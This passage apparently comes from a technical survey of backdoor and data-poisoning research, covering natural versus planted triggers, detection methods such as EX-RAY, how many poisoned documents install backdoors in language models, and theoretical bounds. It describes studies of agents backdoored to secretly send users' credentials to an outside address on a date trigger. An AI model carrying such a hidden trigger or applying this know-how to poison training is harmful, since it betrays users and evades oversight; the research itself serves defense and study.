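Natural triggers succeeded on average 5.4% of the time against StarCoder and 7.1% against DeepSeek-Coder, two models with over a billion parameters, when the task was writing summaries. For comparison, triggers planted by poisoning succeeded close to 100% of the time in defect detection. The high success rates of natural triggers there may be partly due to poor models. With two possible answers, the models classified only 60% to 66% of code samples correctly, so many of their answers may have been easy to change.

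The code study also traced some natural triggers to the training data. In code search and summarization, every CodeBERT trigger it examined contained at least one word that appeared unusually often with the target answer. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing another part. In one case, removing "filename" moved the altered code from an average position 31% of the way down the search results to 41%. But a trigger made only of the five most biased words worked only slightly better than one made of random words.

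Not every trigger that such a search finds is a learned feature. One name that made CodeBERT overlook defects had five parts, one of which, "Choice", never appeared in the defect dataset. The search may have combined learned associations with accidental weaknesses of the model.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), notes that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. The report defines a trojan as something an attacker embeds deliberately, but a model's weights don't show whether anyone intended a backdoor.

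### Methods that tell them apart

During the TrojAI competition, natural backdoors caused many false alarms. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to separate the two by comparing a trigger with the features that distinguish the classes.

One network had a natural trigger for the junco, a small bird. The trigger was a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that resembled a junco's eye and beak, and it made the network misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. A planted trigger, such as a purple polygon, need not resemble the target class.

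For two images $x_V$ and $x_T$, from the original and target classes $V$ and $T$, let $a(x)$ be the activity of the neurons in a late layer and $h$ the rest of the network. EX-RAY searches for the smallest mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, such that

$$h\big(M\odot a(x_V)+(1-M)\odot a(x_T)\big)=V$$

$$h\big(M\odot a(x_T)+(1-M)\odot a(x_V)\big)=T$$

In other words, the image that supplies the activity of the neurons in the mask determines the class. The method computes a mask $M_1$ for clean images of the two classes and a mask $M_2$ for images of the original class with and without the trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

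$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2) > \beta\,\min\left(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\right)$$

Suppose the masks contain ten and eight neurons, share six of them, and the threshold $\beta$ is 0.5. The overlap of six exceeds $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, so the trigger counts as natural. When the overlap is too small, the method also checks whether each mask can substitute for the other.

Liu and colleagues added this test to an existing backdoor scanner. For polygon triggers in the second round of the competition, false alarms fell from 218 to 19 among the 552 clean models, but correct detections also fell, from 254 to 198 out of 276 backdoored models. Across all their main tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections.

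One of EX-RAY's failures fits the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues well. Two classes of artificial traffic sign differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural because it shared so many features with the difference between the classes. Even EX-RAY's successes do not refute the claim that detection requires assumptions, since the method needs clean examples of every class and assumes that natural triggers consist of features that distinguish the classes.

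*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) uses another difference, which is whether a small pattern works in both directions between two classes. If the classes are naturally similar, small patterns of about the same size can turn either class into the other. A planted backdoor usually works in one direction, so the opposite change takes a much larger pattern.

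Planted backdoors may also be easier to remove than natural ones. Liu and colleagues trained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to ignore triggers that a scanner had found, then searched for new ones. The average size of the smallest effective trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted backdoors but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Clean accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point for planted backdoors and 2.8 points for natural ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that Fine-Pruning hardly removed natural backdoors, presumably because they depend on features that the network also uses for clean images.

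The code study found that unlearning could be very effective against natural triggers, lowering their average success rate in UniXcoder's defect detection from 68% to 1%. But the study tested triggers that researchers had already found, so others may have remained.

### How networks represent the two kinds of trigger

The claim that triggers are indistinguishable without assumptions is about data, so it doesn't settle whether trained networks represent planted and natural triggers the same way. Spectral signatures show that these are separate questions, since the poisoned images stood out in the network's representations but not in the pixels.

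*Securing Code Understanding* measured how far planted and natural triggers shifted the internal representation of a piece of code in each of CodeBERT's 12 layers. In the first layer, the planted trigger caused a smaller shift (0.34) than the natural one (0.97). The planted trigger's shift was 1.08 in layer 7, then jumped to 6.66 in layer 8 and reached 7.82 in the last layer. The natural trigger's shift grew gradually to 2.82. In the deeper layers, code with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while code with the natural trigger remained mixed with clean code.

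In images too, the difference between clean and poisoned examples tends to peak at one critical layer, according to *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023).

The comparison in code models suggests a difference in kind, but the planted trigger also worked much more often than the natural one. A trigger that changes nearly every answer should shift the later layers more than one that changes about a third of answers, whatever its origin. Comparing planted and natural triggers with equal success rates would show whether the jump is specific to backdoors or accompanies strong features in general. Which internal components carry a trigger's signal is a separate question that has been studied more in language models.

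*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, with a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. But this requires control over the training process, so the result does not show how networks represent triggers they learn from poisoned data.

### What feature strength explains

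If a trigger is an ordinary feature, its strength is enough to explain how easily networks learn it. The same process that lets a network recognize a rare dog breed from a few pictures would let it learn a red square from a few poisoned ones. Planted triggers may still have larger effects and more specific targets than natural features, but these can be differences of degree. An attacker can choose a pattern that looks the same every time and always appears with the same label, which few natural features do.

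Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the network's output, so saying that networks learn a trigger quickly because it is strong comes close to restating the observation. A full explanation needs properties that researchers can measure before training, such as how visible the trigger is and how consistently it appears with the label. It also needs a reason why those properties matter, such as simplicity bias.

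Natural backdoors are limited evidence of why a few examples are enough to plant a trigger, because many natural triggers are probably common in the training data. Antlers, for example, may appear in a large share of the 5,000 deer pictures in CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison would match a planted trigger with a natural feature that is equally rare, equally visible and equally consistent with its label, and measure the strength of both as the number of examples grows. If the network still learned the planted trigger from fewer examples, these properties would not fully explain backdoors.

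## How many poisoned examples a backdoor takes, from percentages to fixed counts

Until 2025, most researchers stated the size of a poisoning attack as a poisoning rate, which implies that clean data dilute the attack and that a training set ten times as large needs ten times as many poisoned examples. Experiments on language models have since found instead that, over a wide range of dataset sizes, the number of poisoned examples largely determines whether a backdoor forms, and extra clean data make little difference. Several results from 2026 limit that claim. In one, some backdoors formed only when clean data were present.

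### Poisoning rates and early low counts

Most early image experiments used a few datasets of fixed size. One percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is always 500 images, so an experiment that varies the poisoning rate also varies the number of poisoned images and cannot show which one matters.

Some attacks on larger datasets worked at very low poisoning rates. Chen and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition model with about 50 poisoned examples. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned 300 of 3 million captioned images (0.01%) to backdoor a model that matches pictures with text. Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. But the earlier fine-tuning studies did not test how the attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, as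 Alexandra Souly and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The difference between rate and count matters most in the pretraining of language models. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) had shown that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text was enough for several kinds of backdoor, but they trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text. In practice, developers give larger models more. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. With poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a fixed rate and a fixed count then diverge quickly:

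| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to poison 0.1% | Share of the data in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models of these four sizes from scratch. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

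The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the resulting text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

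The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so these final results don't rule out a minimum that grows slowly with the training set. It could have risen from just over 100 documents to 250 while the training set grew about 43-fold. The course of training is stronger evidence for a fixed count. Backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, after they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger models had by then trained on far more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the results of the different models overlapped throughout training.

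A constant count could also come from two opposite effects that cancel out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which should lower the number needed, but they also train on more clean data, which might raise it. The runs with half and twice the usual text separate the two effects for the smaller models, because clean data changes fourfold while model size stays the same, and success still depended on the count in those runs. Souly and colleagues say that model size may help the attack, provided that clean data weaken it at least slightly.

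### Poisoned examples and gradient steps

To test other mixtures with less compute, the researchers resumed pretraining from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger now made the model switch from English to German. They varied how often a batch contained poisoned examples (every batch, every second or every fifth) and the share of poisoned examples in those batches (10%, 25% or 50%). Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

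The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Each batch produces one step, however many poisoned examples it contains. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 pieces of text, so a thousand poisoned examples are spread over about two steps at a density of 50% and about ten at 10%.

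If this is right, it would also explain the fixed count in ordinary pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens containing 250 poisoned documents, or about one per billion tokens, and a Pythia batch has about two million tokens. Nearly every poisoned document is therefore alone in its batch, so the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number of updates that include one.

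Another, simpler reason the amount of clean data doesn't affect the count is that adding clean data also adds training updates. In Li and Liu's analysis of a small network, the time needed to learn a trigger is inversely proportional to the poisoning rate. This is compatible with a fixed count because doubling the clean data roughly doubles both the number of updates needed and the number in one pass through the dataset. The two changes cancel if training covers the whole dataset a fixed number of times. If a developer instead stopped after a fixed number of updates, the model would see fewer poisoned examples at a lower poisoning rate.

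The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no clear difference either. The researchers took Pythia models from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor within four batches.

### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the total amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They saw similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. When the planted behavior was switching to German, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack success rate to pass 80%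 at all three dataset sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The learning rate mattered more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. In the same task, with 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore constant only for a given training procedure.

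The researchers also searched for a formula that relates the attack success rate to the dataset size $n$ and the poison count $\beta$. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they found

$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving this formula for 80% success gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when it is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the measured ones, so the formula is at best a guide to how slowly the requirement grows. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data. For Pythia, the best formula did not include $n$.

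Attack success depended on the order of the examples as well as their number. Attacks worked best when poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When all of them came first, later training on clean data eventually lowered the success rate almost to zero. When they came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, even though 20 at the beginning had some lasting effect. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but they suspect that training on clean data first makes the behavior harder to learn later.

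A backdoor that forms easily may also be easy to remove. Training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The counts for pretraining measure how many poisoned examples it takes to install a backdoor, which may not be enough for it to survive later training.

### Comparison with the capacity bound

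Manoj and Blum's 2021 bound doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, which is consistent with these experiments. However, it grows with the VC dimension, which for neural networks generally rises at least in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model in the pretraining experiments has about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its bound should be higher by a similar factor or more, but 250 documents were enough for both.

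This is consistent with the bound, which has to cover even the worst classifier that fits the data. Gradient descent apparently does not produce such a classifier. A 13-billion-parameter model could fit 250 poisoned documents in far more ways than a 600-million-parameter one, but if training favors simple rules in both, both will learn "after this phrase, write gibberish". The number of examples needed would then depend on how hard the rule is to learn, not on what else the model could have learned. If so, more complicated behaviors should need more examples, but Souly and colleagues leave open whether they do.

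### A higher threshold for a hidden command

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complicated behavior in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands. When the date in its instructions fell in a certain year, the agent was supposed to do what the user asked but also run a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with the year changed and the extra command added.

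The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met this standard, even when poisoned conversations made up almost half of the training set. Backdoors became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

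Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so a developer watching the loss could not have told which runs had a working backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues provide weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues that the poisoning rate doesn't determine whether a backdoor forms. They report no steady trend when they group the runs by rate, because backdoors were less common at rates of 35–45% than at 25–35%. But none of the 18 runs below 15% had a working backdoor, and all four above 65% did. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with many poisoned examples often had a high poisoning rate too. Every run also made two passes through its data, so larger datasets got more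 gradient steps.

The threshold is about ten times the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn to switch languages. It may be higher because the behavior is harder: the agent has to notice a year and insert an exact command into otherwise normal work. But the models, training procedures and standards of success also differed. Fine-tuning the same model on simple and complicated behaviors would show how much the behavior matters.

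### Behaviors that have to survive further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command even after the usual later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through three more stages of training on clean data. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. This measure is generous because a model with an 8% chance of producing the command on each try would succeed on about 93% of prompts.

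At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.7% for a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request and 10.5% for a rare string placed in other text. For the first trigger, the rate fell to 51.9% and 13.1% in the two smaller models. All three sizes had the same amount of clean and poisoned data, so the larger models learned or retained more from the same examples. This supports the possibility that greater model size offsets some of the dilution in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

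Lower poisoning rates mostly failed. With the rare string and the largest model, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but only 0.8% of the time at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues tested each lower rate only once and attribute the slight rise at the lowest one to chance. The model never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor remained.

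Differences between the experiments may explain why 2,500 documents had so little effect in this study when 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues. The 2,500 documents were much shorter, about 200 tokens on average, so the total poisoned text was similar, at roughly 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. The behavior also had to survive three more stages of training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs during pretraining. The tests at low rates used only the weaker trigger. The study shows that 250 documents are not always enough, but it does not test whether the required count grows with the amount of clean data.

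### Backdoors that need clean data

In all these experiments, clean data either had no effect on a backdoor or weakened it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found backdoors that formed only when they diluted the poisoned examples with clean ones.

The main experiment by Clarke and colleagues relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait is not visible there. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These lists contained no German. Without that instruction, the same model produced clean lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned new copies of the model on these lists and asked them ordinary questions.

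A copy trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers to Michael was zero with no poisoned lists, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were. The height of the peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the rate was 36.7% at a poisoned share of 30% and was highest at a share of 35%.

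Longer training does not explain the effect. When trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, the model still gave no German answers after as many training steps as the largest mixture required. When trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it never gave German answers more than 4% of the time. The trigger was essential, because removing the names from all the lists lowered the rate to zero in each of nine settings. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, because the rate was again zero when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists.

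### How contrast creates the trigger condition

In every poisoned list, either the task of continuing numbers or the name Michael could explain the hidden German trait. If all the training examples have both, the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Clean lists have the task but neither the name nor the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, $b_{\text{task}}$ the part that the model attributes to the task, and $b_{\text{trig}}$ the part it attributes to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training on $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples minimizes

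$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the poisoned examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent regularization, which keeps the model close to its original state. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a much more prominent feature than a single name and so takes a smaller change to use. Clean examples penalize any attribution to the task, and $q$, between 0 and 1, is their similarity to the poisoned examples. The share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is then

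$$\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, this gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 3% |
| 30,000 | none | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated ($q=0$) | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, matching ($q=1$) | 76% |
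| 500 | 100,000, matching ($q=1$) | 25% |

Without clean data, the model attributes 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the trigger. Ordinary questions do not involve continuing a list of numbers, so the part attributed to the task does not appear in the model's answers. The model may therefore have learned from the poisoned lists even if its German rate is zero.

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. In one test, Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, together with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network labeled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The network almost always labeled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the added images,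 so the contrast with clean images mattered only for extending the rule to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

The regression model wrongly predicts that poisoned examples alone never create the backdoor. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. The regression model also leaves out batches and the optimizer. Gemma never learned to answer in German in this experiment when trained with a simpler optimizer than the usual one, although the researchers cannot rule out that these runs were too short.

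### When only the count matters

These findings are compatible with a fixed count if the training set already contains enough contrast. With many matching clean examples, the last term in the formula almost vanishes and the share approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$. Clean data are needed to reach that point, but adding more barely changes the share, which then depends on the poison count.

Souly and colleagues' training sets were always past that point. In pretraining, nearly all the text was clean. In the Llama experiments, the researchers matched each poisoned example with one that taught the model to refuse a harmful request without the trigger. They varied the amount of harmless data, so their results show that adding largely unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but they do not show what would happen without the refusals.

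Pallakonda and colleagues did reduce the contrast. Among their runs with working backdoors, 31 of the 36 with at least as many clean as poisoned examples produced models that ran the hidden command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 with more poisoned than clean examples did. With 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored model ran the command on 94% of requests without the trigger. It had learned the behavior but associated it with the task as a whole, much as the regression model predicts. Unlike in the German experiment, the test requests resembled the training task, so this behavior was visible.

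Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum count. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B did not learn the backdoor from 400 poisoned lists, but after training on 500 it answered Michael in German about a fifth of the time. Repeating examples could replace adding new ones. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave rates of 72% and 76.7% in two sets of runs, compared with 84% for a single pass over ten times as many different lists. The backdoor thus seems to depend on the total number of times the model trains on poisoned examples, including repeats.

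Extreme dilution weakened the effect in these experiments. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000, when fewer than one batch in three contained a poisoned list on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. In pretraining, backdoors formed with poisoned documents in a far smaller share of batches, so backdoors do not generally require one per batch. A model may need to see several number lists close together because each contains only a faint trace of German, while a document of gibberish shows the whole behavior.

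Other research has also found dilution. According to Clarke and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr (2023) could not create a general-purpose backdoor by poisoning less than about 5% of human preference ratings. The fixed count is well supported for ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on text when the poisoned examples directly show the behavior, but it is not a general rule for every kind of training.

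### Proofs that one example can be enough

In theory, the count can fall to one if the attacker can make the poisoned example strong enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, by Thorsten Peinemann and colleagues, proves this for an attacker who knows the number of clean examples $n$, the greatest length $R$ of any input, the training method and the range of the model's outputs, but not the individual training examples.

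The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, with the target label. For a linear classifier with weights $f$, training minimizes the sum of the losses plus a penalty on large weights, and a constant $C$ sets the importance of the losses relative to the penalty. Like the random triggers of Manoj and Blum, this direction is nearly at right angles to the clean data when there are many dimensions. Suppose the cosine of its angle with a clean example is never larger than $\tau$. Each clean example can then oppose the poisoned one only slightly. If the classifier had not yet fitted the poisoned example, its score on that example would satisfy

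$$f\cdot x_p \geq C\,(r^2 - n\tau R\,r)$$

The classifier fits the example once the score reaches 1, and the right side exceeds 1 if

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of $x_p$ to any input, which outweighs the rest of the classifier's score.

The required strength can be very large. Suppose there are 10,000 clean images of 3,072 numbers each, as in CIFAR-10, with $R = 1$ and $C = 1$. A random direction is unlikely to have a cosine above 0.1 with any of them, so $\tau = 0.1$ is a safe choice. The poisoned example then has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean image, and doubling the dataset doubles this length. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every clean example works against the backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker examples worked every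 time in their experiments on images, text and tables, but they did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned example.

The result for neural networks covers any number of layers but needs further assumptions. The network must use ReLU without bias terms and have very wide layers, and training must move its weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. The attacker must also know how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A strong enough trigger therefore makes the network process any input as an enlarged copy of the poisoned example with a small disturbance. Such a trigger changes the input far more than a patch in the corner of a photograph, which leaves most of the picture unchanged.

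The proofs say more about ordinary triggers when the clean data do not use the attacker's direction at all. Then $\tau$ is zero, and a linear classifier learns the backdoor if $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the dataset. The poisoned classifier also gives exactly the same answers on clean data as one trained without the poisoned example. The same reasoning extends to $k$ identical poisoned examples, which are enough if

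$$k > \frac{1}{C r^2}$$

With $C = 1$, a trigger of strength 0.1 would need just over 100 poisoned examples, whether there were a thousand clean examples or a billion. A phrase that never occurs in clean text is close to such an unused direction, so this is a simple model of why a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough. This result depends on how the penalty on large weights changes with the dataset. If training minimized the average loss instead of the sum and kept the same penalty, each poisoned example would count for less as clean data were added, and the poisoning rate would matter again.

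## Mathematical models of trigger strength and feature learning, 2023 to 2026

As the proofs for a single poisoned example show, attackers can make up for having few poisoned examples by using a stronger trigger. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers used simpler models of the data to calculate how much stronger the trigger must be as poisoned examples become rarer. That increase depends on whether the network can learn a feature for the trigger during training.

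### Distance from the clean data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a two-class classifier. The attacker poisons each training example with probability $\rho$ by adding a fixed trigger $\eta$ to the input and changing the label to the target class. An attack counts as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's errors on clean inputs.

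If the error is the average gap between the model's probability and the correct one, their upper bounds are

$$r_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{r+h}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{trigger}} \leq \frac{r+h}{\rho}$$

The first quantity, $r$, is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. This error usually shrinks as the training set grows. The second, $h$, is the share of clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The bounds hold for any trigger perpendicular to the line between the two class averages, and for other triggers if they are long enough.

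Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the data, and clean inputs follow a bell curve along the trigger's direction with a standard deviation of 1. With a trigger of length 8, about 4.6% of clean inputs lie more than 2 from their average. Dividing that share by the poisoning rate, 0.01, gives a bound above 4, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. With a trigger of length 16, about 0.006% lie more than 4 from the average, and $h$ adds 0.6 percentage points to the bound.

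Wang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate, the direction and length of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data together determine the outcome of a backdoor attack. A higher poisoning rate improves the attack but can harm clean accuracy. A longer trigger improves both, because it moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest, which for bell-shaped data is the direction of least variance.

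For bell-shaped data, the square of the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles $\ln n$, so the trigger has to be about 40% longer. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. The researchers use this to explain why triggers can work even when people cannot see them.

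They also tested trigger strength on real images from CIFAR-10. Raising a patch's pixel values from 15 to 30, on a scale that goes up to 255, increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. They tested trigger direction in a simulation with two-dimensional data. The attack worked best when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class averages, but this was also the direction of least variance, so either property could explain the result.

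All these results assume that the poisoning rate stays constant as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues left open the question of when an attack can succeed if the rate falls toward zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* responds to that question with proofs about attacks that use a single poisoned example.

### Kernel methods and lazy training

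The simulation used kernel smoothing, which predicts an input's label by averaging the labels of the training examples, giving nearby ones more weight. Under this method, a strong trigger can outweigh a large amount of clean data. Suppose an example at distance $d$ has weight $e^{-d^2/2}$, and a triggered test input is at distance 1 from a single poisoned example and distance 3 from a thousand clean ones. The poisoned example has a weight of 0.61 and the clean examples have a combined weight of 11, so the poisoned example contributes 5% of the average. If a stronger trigger moves the test input and the poisoned example together to a distance of 5 from the clean examples, the combined weight of the clean examples falls to 0.004, and the poisoned example contributes more than 99%.

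According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that in kernel smoothing with unlimited data from one type of bell-shaped distribution, a strong trigger can offset a low poisoning rate without harming clean accuracy. But the calculation works only if the poisoned example resembles the test input in everything except the trigger, and two photographs with the same patch usually differ in most other pixels. This may be one reason the backdoor in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* mostly failed with the Laplace kernel, which also relies on nearby examples.

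Neural networks have a kernel of a different kind. If training takes very small steps on half the total squared error, a network's output for an input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big(f(x_s)-y_s\big)\,K(x,x_s)$$

The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x_s)$ compares the gradients of the output at $x$ and $x_s$, so it measures how much fitting the training example $x_s$ also changes the output at $x$. In lazy training, $K$ hardly changes, so the network relies on similarities determined by its random initial weights. With feature learning, $K$ changes, and inputs that share a useful feature can become more similar.

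For a linear classifier, $K(x,x_s)$ is the inner product of the two inputs. If both contain a trigger of strength $\alpha$, the trigger adds $\alpha^2$ to it. If a share $\pi$ of the training examples is poisoned, the trigger's total effect is therefore proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect.

### A neuron that detects the trigger

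*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, by Issam Seddik and Mohamed El Amine Seddik, compares this with a model that can learn a feature for the trigger. The inputs come from two equally common classes, one with label $+1$ and mean $\mu$, the other with label $-1$ and mean $-\mu$. Within each class, they follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the $+1$ class, adds $\alpha v$ to each input, and changes the label to $-1$. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. Because the $+1$ class is half the data, $\pi = 1\%$ corresponds to a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

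Two numbers describe the geometry:

$$S=\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad T=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

$S$ is half the distance between the two class averages, in units of the ordinary variation of the data. $T$ is the length of a trigger of strength 1 in the same units, so a trigger of strength $\alpha$ moves an input by $\alpha T$. The main results assume that the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

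The model is a single neuron with a linear part and a quadratic part:

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c$$

The sign of $f(x)$ is the model's answer. The weights $w$ and the constant $c$ form a linear classifier. The vector $u$ is the direction of the feature, scaled so that $u^\top x$ has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the model uses the square of that feature. Training uses unlimited data and minimizes the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label.

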